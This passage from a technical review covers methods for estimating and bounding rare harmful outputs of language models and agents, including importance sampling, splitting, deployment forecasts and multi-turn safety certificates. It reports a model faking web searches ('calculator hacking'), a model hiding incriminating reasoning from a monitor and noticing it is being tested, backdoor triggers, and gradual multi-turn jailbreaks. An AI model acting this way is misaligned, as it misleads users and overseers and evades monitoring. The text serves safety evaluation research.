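The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful answer, but a single run can still be far off. If a third harmful answer, C, has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ under the real model and 10⁻⁶ under the proposal, the true rate rises to 6 × 10⁻⁴. In 999 runs out of 1,000, C never appears and the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴. In the remaining run, C appears with a weight of 500 and pushes the estimate above 0.5. A tester who does one run will therefore almost certainly report about a sixth of the true rate, and will see no sign of the error because the 600 harmful samples will have steady weights.

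#### Importance sampling for language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a different form of the problem for language models. They used greedy decoding and drew the inputs at random, so the rare event was an input that made a particular token the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe how two estimators for this problem performed on probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The second estimator splits each of the network's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n inputs into n² artificial ones. The parts are not independent, and the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

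In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the query and use an unsafe variant of the model as the proposal. Much as Nazeri and colleagues do, they find a harmful direction in the activations, then add it while the model writes. To keep the importance weights manageable, they return to the normal model after the first few tokens and blend the two models' token probabilities. They tested five small chat models on 313 harmful requests, with a trained classifier as the oracle. The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for rates around 10⁻⁴.

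That agreement is little evidence that the method is accurate at lower rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, and the comparison excludes every query whose samples contained none. The method also gives estimates such as 5 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4 on one request, and the experiment does not check any estimate that small.

A tester can guard against missed answers like C by drawing half of the complete responses from the real model, which also keeps every weight at or below 2. But an answer that the unsafe variant never gives then appears at only half its natural rate, so ruling it out takes twice as many draws as ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models token by token, which makes every answer possible but puts no useful limit on the weights of long answers. Importance sampling can produce a good estimate with far fewer draws,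 but a guarantee that covers answers the proposal rarely or never produces still takes at least as many draws as ordinary sampling.

### Copying the promising partial answers

Splitting methods draw every token from the real model and use more of their computation on partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight. At set points, they group the answers by the model's internal activations, copy answers in sparse groups, drop some in crowded groups, and divide each group's weight equally among its members.

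For example, suppose the program starts with 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After ten tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and 2 have begun to comply. The program continues with 50 answers in each group, so each refusing answer has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each complying one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the complying answers end in harm and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers. Bad grouping only makes it noisier. A tester who changes the definition of harm can rescore the same answers, because they come from the real model.

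Splitting relies on answers becoming harmful gradually, so that it can copy the ones that are partway there. Nazeri and colleagues found a case where this would probably fail. In one of their experiments, a single unlikely token, always among the ten most probable, led Llama 3.2 to harmful answers whenever the search chose it. If such a token has a probability of 10⁻⁹, splitting has no intermediate stage to copy and must draw the token by chance, as ordinary sampling does.

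Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. They break one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one sample in ten passes each of six stages, the event's probability is 10⁻⁶. They sample artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the fit. When under- and overestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on small transformers with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer may reasonably prefer the recombination method for a failure that must not happen, even though it is less accurate.

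Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly edit a finished text and accept or reject each edit, so that the text drifts towards the rare kind. Nazeri and colleagues mention two other approaches. Stephen Zhao and his co-authors guide partial answers with a trained predictor of harm, and Højmark and colleagues break a rare behavior into parts. Nazeri and colleagues correctly object that all such work provides only empirical estimates and therefore can't certify safety, but their own sound bounds are too far apart to settle a release decision either.

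### Forecasts checked against deployment

The experiments above compare an estimate with a larger sample from the same source, but real users may send different inputs. OpenAI has tested whether estimates hold for real use by predicting failure rates before a release and measuring them afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model and replace its last reply with one from the new model. An automated grader labels these replies and later labels real replies from the released model.

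*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. A forecast of no change also does well, because many rates barely move between models. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate than two alternatives: the previous model's rate, and a prediction based on difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. The difficult prompts cover only nine of the categories.

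| Simulation closer than | Rate changed by at least 1.5× | Rate changed less | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
| A prediction from difficult prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |

The simulation is most useful when a category's rate changes a lot, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and over all 20 categories the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change.

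The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They froze the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but the predictions included a software change made after the model's release.

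Outsiders can try something similar with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the observed rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to agents and tool use than for the rest.

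These checks are limited because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so if it misses some kind of failure, the two rates can agree and both be wrong. The simulation also uses ordinary sampling, which OpenAI says can't measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation only with the same users, and OpenAI's test of a change in users involved no extrapolation. Neither compared an extrapolated rate with real traffic, which would be needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

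### Whether such estimates should inform a release

The argument for using these forecasts is that a developer has to decide somehow, and the alternatives are to treat unobserved failures as impossible or to use the 3/n bound, which is too loose at the scale of a billion uses. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 50 can still distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹². Forecasts also improve with use, because each release shows how accurate the last forecast was. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as queries arrive, which would give warning before the first failure.

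OpenAI already uses forecasts in this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehavior and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, drew 73. The gap is too large to be chance, and comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some errors that would distort an absolute rate. Neither model drew a flag at the highest severity, but by the rule of three this shows only that each rate is below about one in 18,000. The comparison is also weakened because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On the tasks where neither model showed this awareness,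 Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

A forecast of failures is easier to act on than a forecast of safety. If the fitted line predicts that some query among 100,000 will fail half the time, the developer can generate 100,000 queries and look for it. If the line predicts no failures in ten billion queries, no practical test can confirm the forecast, and the developer has to rely on the assumptions behind the line. There are three main reasons to doubt those assumptions.

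#### The tail may change shape

The line describes the queries that produced the ten highest scores. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of another kind, say a request in an unusual format, and fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these. The ten points may still lie on a straight line, and the forecast may be accurate for every ordinary query. But a million queries will include about ten of the unusual kind, and the probability that at least one of them fails is 99.3%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing one unusual query.

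Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries. Their forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the 7,725 results at random into two parts, so nearly every request in the second part also appeared in the first, worded differently.

#### An unsampled mechanism leaves no trace

A hidden trigger is the extreme case, where a model has been trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise. Queries without the phrase could have the same elicitation probabilities as they would for a harmless model, so no analysis of those probabilities could tell the two models apart. Importance sampling over answers doesn't help because it keeps the query fixed. Searching over inputs could help, but a search that never finds the phrase gives an estimate of zero, as Wu and Hilton's did for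 the rarest tokens.

Simulated deployment is better at catching new mechanisms that ordinary conversations trigger. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the replays would have caught it before release. But that behavior was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. They also warn that old conversations may never exercise a model's new abilities. To find such failures, a developer needs other evidence, for example from people who deliberately look for triggers or inspect the training data.

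#### Adaptive users don't draw from a fixed distribution

Every forecast here treats queries as independent draws, and Jones and colleagues say that their simulated attackers don't adapt. A real attacker who nearly succeeds changes a few words and tries again. Angell and colleagues show how much rewording can matter, even without any intent to attack, by having another model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.28 for the worst rewording. An attacker who could try all 25 would need a few dozen attempts, while a forecast based on the original wording would suggest millions.

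One remedy is to forecast from the attacker's queries instead of ordinary traffic, since the fitted line works for any fixed source of queries. But attackers learn from a released model and from each other, so the source changes after the forecast. For the Astra release, OpenAI ran automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their approach, and it reported the worst result for each number of attempts. This measures the model against those attackers without extrapolation, but a more inventive attacker could still do better.

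## Whether per-step bounds combine into a bound on a whole run

The bounds and estimates so far concern one answer to one query. An agent's run may take hundreds of steps, and whoever deploys it wants to know the chance that any of them does harm. Because the number of possible runs multiplies with every step, one approach is to bound the failure probability of a single step and calculate a bound for the whole run from that. Two rules of probability allow this calculation, but only if the step failure rates refer to the histories each rule requires, and testers rarely have such rates.

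### The sum rule and the product rule

In a run of T steps, the history h before each step is the whole context at that point. The per-step failure probability p(h) is the probability that the next step violates the specification given h, and it can vary greatly between histories.

The sum rule, also known as the union bound, is

> P(some step fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

where ε_t is the probability that step t fails in a run of the real system. The rule needs no independence. A run in which two steps fail counts twice on the right and only once on the left, so related failures can only make the sum too high. But ε_t has a precise meaning. It is the average of p(h) over the histories that the system itself produces before step t, each weighted by how often it occurs.

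The product rule starts from a stronger premise. Suppose p(h) is at most ε after every violation-free history that the run can reach. Then

> P(no step fails) ≥ (1 − ε)^T

This formula doesn't require the steps to be independent either. The probability that the first t steps are all safe is the probability that the first t − 1 are safe, times the probability that step t is safe given that they were. By the premise, the second factor is at least 1 − ε whatever the earlier steps contained, so repeating the argument T times gives the formula. For a fixed environment, it would be enough for the average of p(h) over the safe histories at each step to stay below ε. The stronger premise still holds when somebody else influences which history occurs.

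When Tε is small, the two rules give almost the same answer. With ε = 0.1%, the chance of a failure in 100 steps is at most 10% by the sum rule and 9.5% by the product rule. Over 1,000 steps, the sum rule gives 100%, which is uninformative, and the product rule gives 63%. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, ε has to be about 0.001%.

The filter of Emde and colleagues, described earlier, does meet the premise of the product rule, because it limits the probability of releasing a given response whatever the prompt, and a conversation history is just a longer prompt. If the limit for some forbidden response is 10⁻¹⁰ per answer, the chance that it appears anywhere in 1,000 answers is at most 10⁻⁷, even if the user chooses each message after reading the last reply. BEAVER's intervals don't combine this way, because each holds for one prompt and the next step has a different one.

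### Rates measured on the wrong histories

Testers often measure a step's failure rate on a fixed set of histories, such as recorded conversations or hand-written scenarios. This rate supports neither rule, because an average doesn't bound the failure rate on the worst history. The average is also taken over the test set's histories rather than the histories that the run produces.

Suppose an agent clears temporary files in two steps. In the first, it notes which folder to clear. In 95% of runs it writes out the full path, and in the other 5% it uses an abbreviation. Neither note does any harm, and a reviewer would pass both. In the second step it deletes files. After a full path it deletes the wrong ones 0.1% of the time, and after an abbreviation 50% of the time. The failure rate at step two is

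> 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

If all of a tester's recorded histories contain full paths, the tester will measure a 0.1% chance of a wrong deletion, which is 26 times too low. Taking more samples from the same histories will not correct this. If the agent goes through this pair of steps 40 times, starting afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 65%, while the tester's figure would give 4%.

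Both rules give correct bounds here when used properly. The first step never fails, so the sum rule gives 2.6%. The product rule has to use the worst history, so it gives 50%, which is nearly useless.

A fixed test set can still give a valid bound if the tester can show that no history is more than c times as common in real runs as in the test set. The real failure rate at a given step is then at most c times the measured rate. For example, if 1% of the test histories contained the abbreviation, the measured rate would be 0.6% and c would be 5, so the bound would be 3.0%. However, c can grow with the length of the history. If each step can be 1.1 times as likely in use as in the test, c may reach 117 after 50 steps. If the test set leaves out any history that real runs contain, no finite c exists.

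The simplest remedy is to test complete runs. If n independent runs in the right environment contain no violation, the rule of three limits the failure probability of a whole run to about 3/n, without combining per-step bounds. Counting steps instead of runs does not give a tighter bound. Suppose 3,000 runs of 100 steps are all clean, which makes 300,000 clean steps. Even if those steps were independent, they would give a bound of 10⁻⁵ per step, and multiplying by 100 steps gives 10⁻³, the same as 3/3,000. Per-step bounds are therefore worth combining mainly when they come from something other than sampled runs, such as a calculation on the model.

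### Harm that no single step shows

Both rules bound the chance that some step fails, so they depend on what counts as a failing step. An oracle that checks each step in isolation will miss harm that is visible only across the whole run, like the leak of a confidential file described earlier.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, formally define such harm in conversations as conversational risk accumulation. It occurs when a conversation as a whole violates the policy, a scorer that sees one turn at a time rates every turn below its alarm threshold, and a scorer that also sees the earlier turns would raise an alarm. In one variety, a user splits a forbidden request into narrow technical questions, each acceptable on its own, and combines the answers. A per-step failure rate of zero, measured with the turn-by-turn scorer, would be accurate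 but would not protect against this harm.

The fix is to redefine a step failure, so that step t fails if the run up to and including step t violates the specification and the run up to step t−1 did not. Both rules then apply unchanged, but the oracle has to read the whole history. An oracle that starts afresh with each run will still miss harm that somebody spreads over several runs. Oracles that read the whole history vary a lot in quality. Mishra and colleagues scored 972 conversations of three user turns each, of which 750 were gradual attacks written by people and 222 were ordinary chats. Their own small model, trained only on synthetic conversations, rated a random attack above a random ordinary chat 92% of the time. Two existing safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, did so 70% and 99.7% of the time, respectively.

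### How small deviations change later inputs

In imitation learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by copying an expert's recorded actions. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next token of texts that people wrote. In use, however, a model continues text that it wrote itself, so its inputs can differ from those it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's influence on its own later inputs can make its errors grow with the square of the run's length.

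Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, measured on situations that the expert reached. By the sum rule, the chance that it has departed from the expert's path by step t is at most tε. After a departure it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, where in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. The expected number of mistakes at step t is then at most tε, and over the whole run

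> ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell state the bound as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average rate of disagreement with the expert, so it also covers rates that differ between steps. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, testing on situations the expert reaches gives an expected 0.1 mistakes per run. If one mistake makes every later step a mistake too, the expected number in the model's own runs is about 4.9.

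The growth isn't an artefact of the proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor outputs a sequence one item at a time. It has an error rate of ε when it receives the correct previous item, and the expected number of mistakes when it continues from its own output is

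> T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula fits a sequence in which each item follows from the one before, so a slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip reverses it by chance. For ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, close to the worst case.

These results concern the number of mistakes, whereas a safety guarantee usually concerns whether any mistake occurs. The bound on that probability grows only linearly with the length of the run, because the first departure from the expert always happens on the expert's own path. The chance of any departure is therefore at most Tε, even though the tester measured ε on a fixed set of expert histories. If the expert is safe and every departure counts as a failure, the fixed test set is enough. In the deletion example, the abbreviation would count as a departure, giving a valid bound of 5% + 0.1% = 5.1%. This approach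 suits systems that should follow a fixed procedure. It is of little use for a language model, because nearly every text it writes departs from the recorded one somewhere, and most of the departures are harmless.

#### Training on the learner's own histories

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, moving gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one. Ross and colleagues simplified this into an algorithm called DAgger, which first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the policy acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the algorithm adds these corrections to the data and retrains on everything collected so far. The training data therefore comes to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

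The reward for this is a better bound. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the learner itself reaches, its extra cost over the run is at most

> uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. Voting and other forms of error correction help long runs for a similar reason. When no recovery is possible, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic bound returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that this is unavoidable, in the sense that methods which consult the expert during training can't beat plain copying in the worst case. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a database is in such a position, since no later step, by an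 expert or anyone else, brings it back.

DAgger reduces a policy's failure rate on the histories the policy itself produces, but doesn't certify that rate. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly T rounds, at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well in the situations it reaches itself as the best available policy does on all the data collected. How well that best policy does still has to be measured.

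#### A bound that skips the steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a sharper result for behavior cloning, or plain copying of an expert, when the learner trains with the log loss, as language models do. The log loss of a demonstration is the sum, over its steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. This sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration, so minimizing it fits the distribution of complete runs all at once.

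When the expert is deterministic, the learner's shortfall in expected reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

> R · log(|Π|/α) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and 1 − α is the confidence. The length of the run doesn't appear in the bound. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so for the same n the error per step is lower, which offsets the longer run.

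The bound depends on three premises. The expert's policy has to be among the candidates; otherwise the bound again includes a factor of the run's length. The learner has to use the same parameters at every step, because a separate policy for each step would make |Π| grow with the length. R has to stay fixed as runs get longer, which is natural for safety, where a run scores 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. For experts who act at random, the number of demonstrations can still grow with the square of the length when reward accumulates at every step. In Foster and colleagues' test on a language of matched brackets, the shortfall grew with the length of the strings.

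The bound is not useful in practice for a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion. By this crude count, the bound only becomes informative after more than 78 billion complete demonstrations. The theorem is more useful for explaining why long generations don't have to go wrong and which conditions prevent this.

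### Attackers who read the replies

All of the above assumes a non-adversarial environment. An attacker chooses each message after reading the model's last reply, and can use what the model's random draws have revealed.

Suppose a chatbot opens each conversation in one of ten styles, chosen uniformly at random, and each style has its own follow-up message that makes the chatbot reveal a password. If an attacker writes both messages in advance, the second can match only one style, so for any fixed pair of messages the chatbot reveals the password with probability at most 10%. But an attacker who reads the first reply before choosing the second message can recognize the style, send the matching message and succeed every time.

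Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in the proof behind randomized smoothing, which protects an image classifier by adding random noise to the input before classifying it. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy versions of the original and shifted images form two overlapping clouds of the same round shape, and the overlap limits how much the classifier's answer can change. This proof doesn't extend to a game-playing agent that adds noise to each observation. In their two-step game, the attacker can infer the noise from the agent's first action and choose the second disturbance to suit. The attacked observations then no longer form a shifted copy of the original cloud, even though the true observations never change.

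Earlier work had avoided the problem by proving that an attack can't change the agent's action at any step. One changed action anywhere then leaves no usable guarantee for the whole game. That is wasteful in a game like Pong, where the move matters only when the ball is close to the paddle. Kumar and colleagues instead certify the result of the whole game. They give the attacker a total budget B, the square root of the summed squares of all the disturbances, which the attacker can divide among the steps while the game goes on. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any such attack it reaches the score with probability at least

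> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where σ is the size of the added noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For p = 99%, the guarantee is 91% when B equals σ and 63% when B is twice σ. Adaptive attackers required a new proof, but the formula is the same as for a single image. In the worst case, an adaptive attacker does no better than one who spends the whole budget on the first observation.

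The formula doesn't include the number of steps T, but the total budget B can grow with it. If an attacker can disturb every observation by 0.1σ, B is 0.1σ times the square root of T. It reaches σ after 100 steps and 3σ after 900, where the guarantee has fallen to 25%. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a single round of Pong, which takes around 100 steps, but report that the certificates don't scale to a full game. The value of p comes from 10,000 sampled games in one environment, so the result is a confidence bound for that environment. The method also depends on adding a little numerical noise to an observation, which has no exact equivalent for text.

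### A certificate for whole conversations

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, apply the product rule to conversations with a language model. Their framework, MTCR, represents the conversation so far as a point in space, which they call its state. Some states are safe and the rest are unsafe. At each turn, an attacker who knows the state sends any message within a few character edits of a reference message. Let p be the probability that the conversation stays safe for one more turn, in the worst case over every safe state and every allowed message. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least

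> p^k

The proof is the same as for the product rule above, and it covers adaptive attackers because p is already a bound for the worst message in the worst state. If p is 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. It stays above 0.90 for only two turns.

Liu and colleagues also proved that no better bound is possible in general. They constructed a system in which each new state is drawn at random, independently of the conversation and the attacker, and is safe with probability p. Its chance of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k, so a guarantee based only on the per-turn probability must shrink exponentially with the number of turns.

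#### Grouping conversations into modes

MTCR uses the tendency of conversations to stay on a topic. It divides the safe states into regions called modes. For each mode, it takes the worst-case probability that a turn keeps the conversation safe and in that mode, and for each pair of modes, the worst-case probability that a switch between them is safe. Multiplying these probabilities along each possible sequence of modes and taking the smallest product gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole conversation stays safe.

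In the paper's worked example, p is 0.9, so the plain product rule gives 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 after 20 turns. Suppose turns within a mode are safe with probability 0.98 and switches with probability 0.7, and the conversation switches at most three times. The bound becomes

> 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243

or twice as much. The gain depends entirely on the number of switches. With five switches the mode bound is still slightly ahead, at 0.124, and with six it falls to 0.089. Nothing in the example stops an attacker from changing the subject more often, and an attack that escalates gradually does so by design. The starting figure matters too. If p were 0.95, the plain rule would give 0.36 and beat the mode bound of 0.243.

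#### The persistence condition

Their other condition, safety persistence, uses the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. It holds if, from every safe state and against every allowed attack, there is a probability of at least β that the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of that distance. Liu and colleagues prove that the conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k, and also at least 1 − k(1 − β), the bound given by the sum rule.

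The theorem about β^k is correct, but it doesn't improve on the product rule, p^k. The paper presents it as an improvement whenever β is larger than p, which its own definitions rule out. A turn that meets the persistence condition is by definition safe, so in every state the chance of persistence is at most the chance of safety, and β is at most p. One of the paper's examples compares β = 0.98, which allows five turns at 90% safety, with p = 0.9, which allows one. But if β is 0.98, then p is at least 0.98, and the product rule also allows five turns.

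A third bound, which combines modes with persistence, has a similar defect. Its formula equals the mode bound multiplied by β once for every switch, so it can't exceed the mode bound. Yet in the Llama 2 experiments the reported combined bound is higher than the reported mode bound at every length, for instance 0.36 against 0.34 at five turns, so the figures can't all be correct values of the formulas.

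#### What the experiments estimate

The theorems hold for the true worst-case probabilities, but the experiments use estimates from samples. For each mode, Liu and colleagues drew 100 randomly edited messages and took the share of safe replies as the probability for that mode. This estimates average behavior under random edits, while the theorem requires the probability for the worst edit in the worst state. They used the lower end of a confidence interval for β, but that accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between typical and worst cases. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, even 100 safe replies out of 100 would support a safe-reply probability of only about 97% per turn, which gives 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 over 20 turns.

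The modes come from 500 ordinary, safe conversations. A small sentence-encoding model turned them into points, and a clustering program sorted the points into groups. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe state, but the program set each region's radius to include only 90% of its group. The theorem also requires the next reply to depend on the conversation only through its point. A real language model reads the full text, so two conversations with similar points may lead to very different replies.

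The table shows the resulting figures for three of the six models, along with the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe throughout an attack escalating from harmless questions to a forbidden request.

| Model | Turns | Plain product rule | MTCR | Stayed safe under the escalating attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |
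| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |

The observed safety is above the MTCR figure in every row, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the attacks don't violate the bound. This is weak confirmation because the attack followed fixed templates and they describe it as weaker than the adaptive original, so a better attacker might have pushed the observed safety below the figure. Even if the bounds hold, the best one in the table allows a 45% chance of failure within five turns.

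The certificate also doesn't cover the escalating attack. It applies only to messages within five character edits of a reference message, such as a request for a lock-picking tutorial with a few typos. An attacker who starts with home improvement, moves on to locks, and then asks for the tutorial leads up to that request with messages that differ from the reference in meaning and in nearly every word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that extending the framework to changes of meaning requires only a per-turn guarantee that covers them. But that guarantee would have to hold for every message an attacker might think of, after every safe conversation, which is the premise of the product rule and the hardest part of the problem.

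## Error correction and correlated errors in long runs

The common argument that long runs must fail because errors accumulate assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps gets through 100 steps without one 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. Any constant error rate above zero makes failure almost certain in a long enough run.

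The argument that errors accumulate over a long run doesn't require them to be independent. It needs only a lower limit on the per-step failure probability, whereas the product rule used an upper limit to give a guarantee for the whole run. If the chance of a fatal error is at least ε after every error-free history, an error-free run of T steps has probability at most (1 − ε)^T, however the errors are related. Long runs can avoid this decline only if the chance of a fatal error becomes very small after some histories, or if something stops errors from being fatal.

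### Whether the error rate is constant

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that runs AI agents on software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to human working time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the working time at which the curve predicts 50% success. The horizon is therefore measured in human time rather than agent steps, and it reflects only errors that make the whole task fail.

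*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human task time explained METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

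A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues at METR measured it as four to six times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter κ that lets the failure rate fall during a task (κ below 1) or rise (κ above 1). Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord abandoned the constant-rate hypothesis on this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

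The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three kinds of curve give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| Log-logistic, the form METR uses, with slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |

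The data don't determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

#### A falling average can hide constant rates

Even a perfectly measured curve of success against task length wouldn't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of length, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is 50% on one-hour tasks and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% on two-hour tasks, where a single constant rate would give 25%. The average failure rate appears to fall because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord raised this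 possibility in a footnote in 2025.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two one-hour runs both succeed as often as one two-hour run does. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, the same as a single run of a two-hour task. If both runs succeed more often than that, the second hour of a task must be riskier than the first.

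Zhao found no evidence in METR's data of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, the comparison pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, it did so for none of ten models. These results depend on the assumptions that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for people. A constant rate is therefore still a reasonable working assumption, but the data don't establish either that assumption or the falling rate that replaced it.

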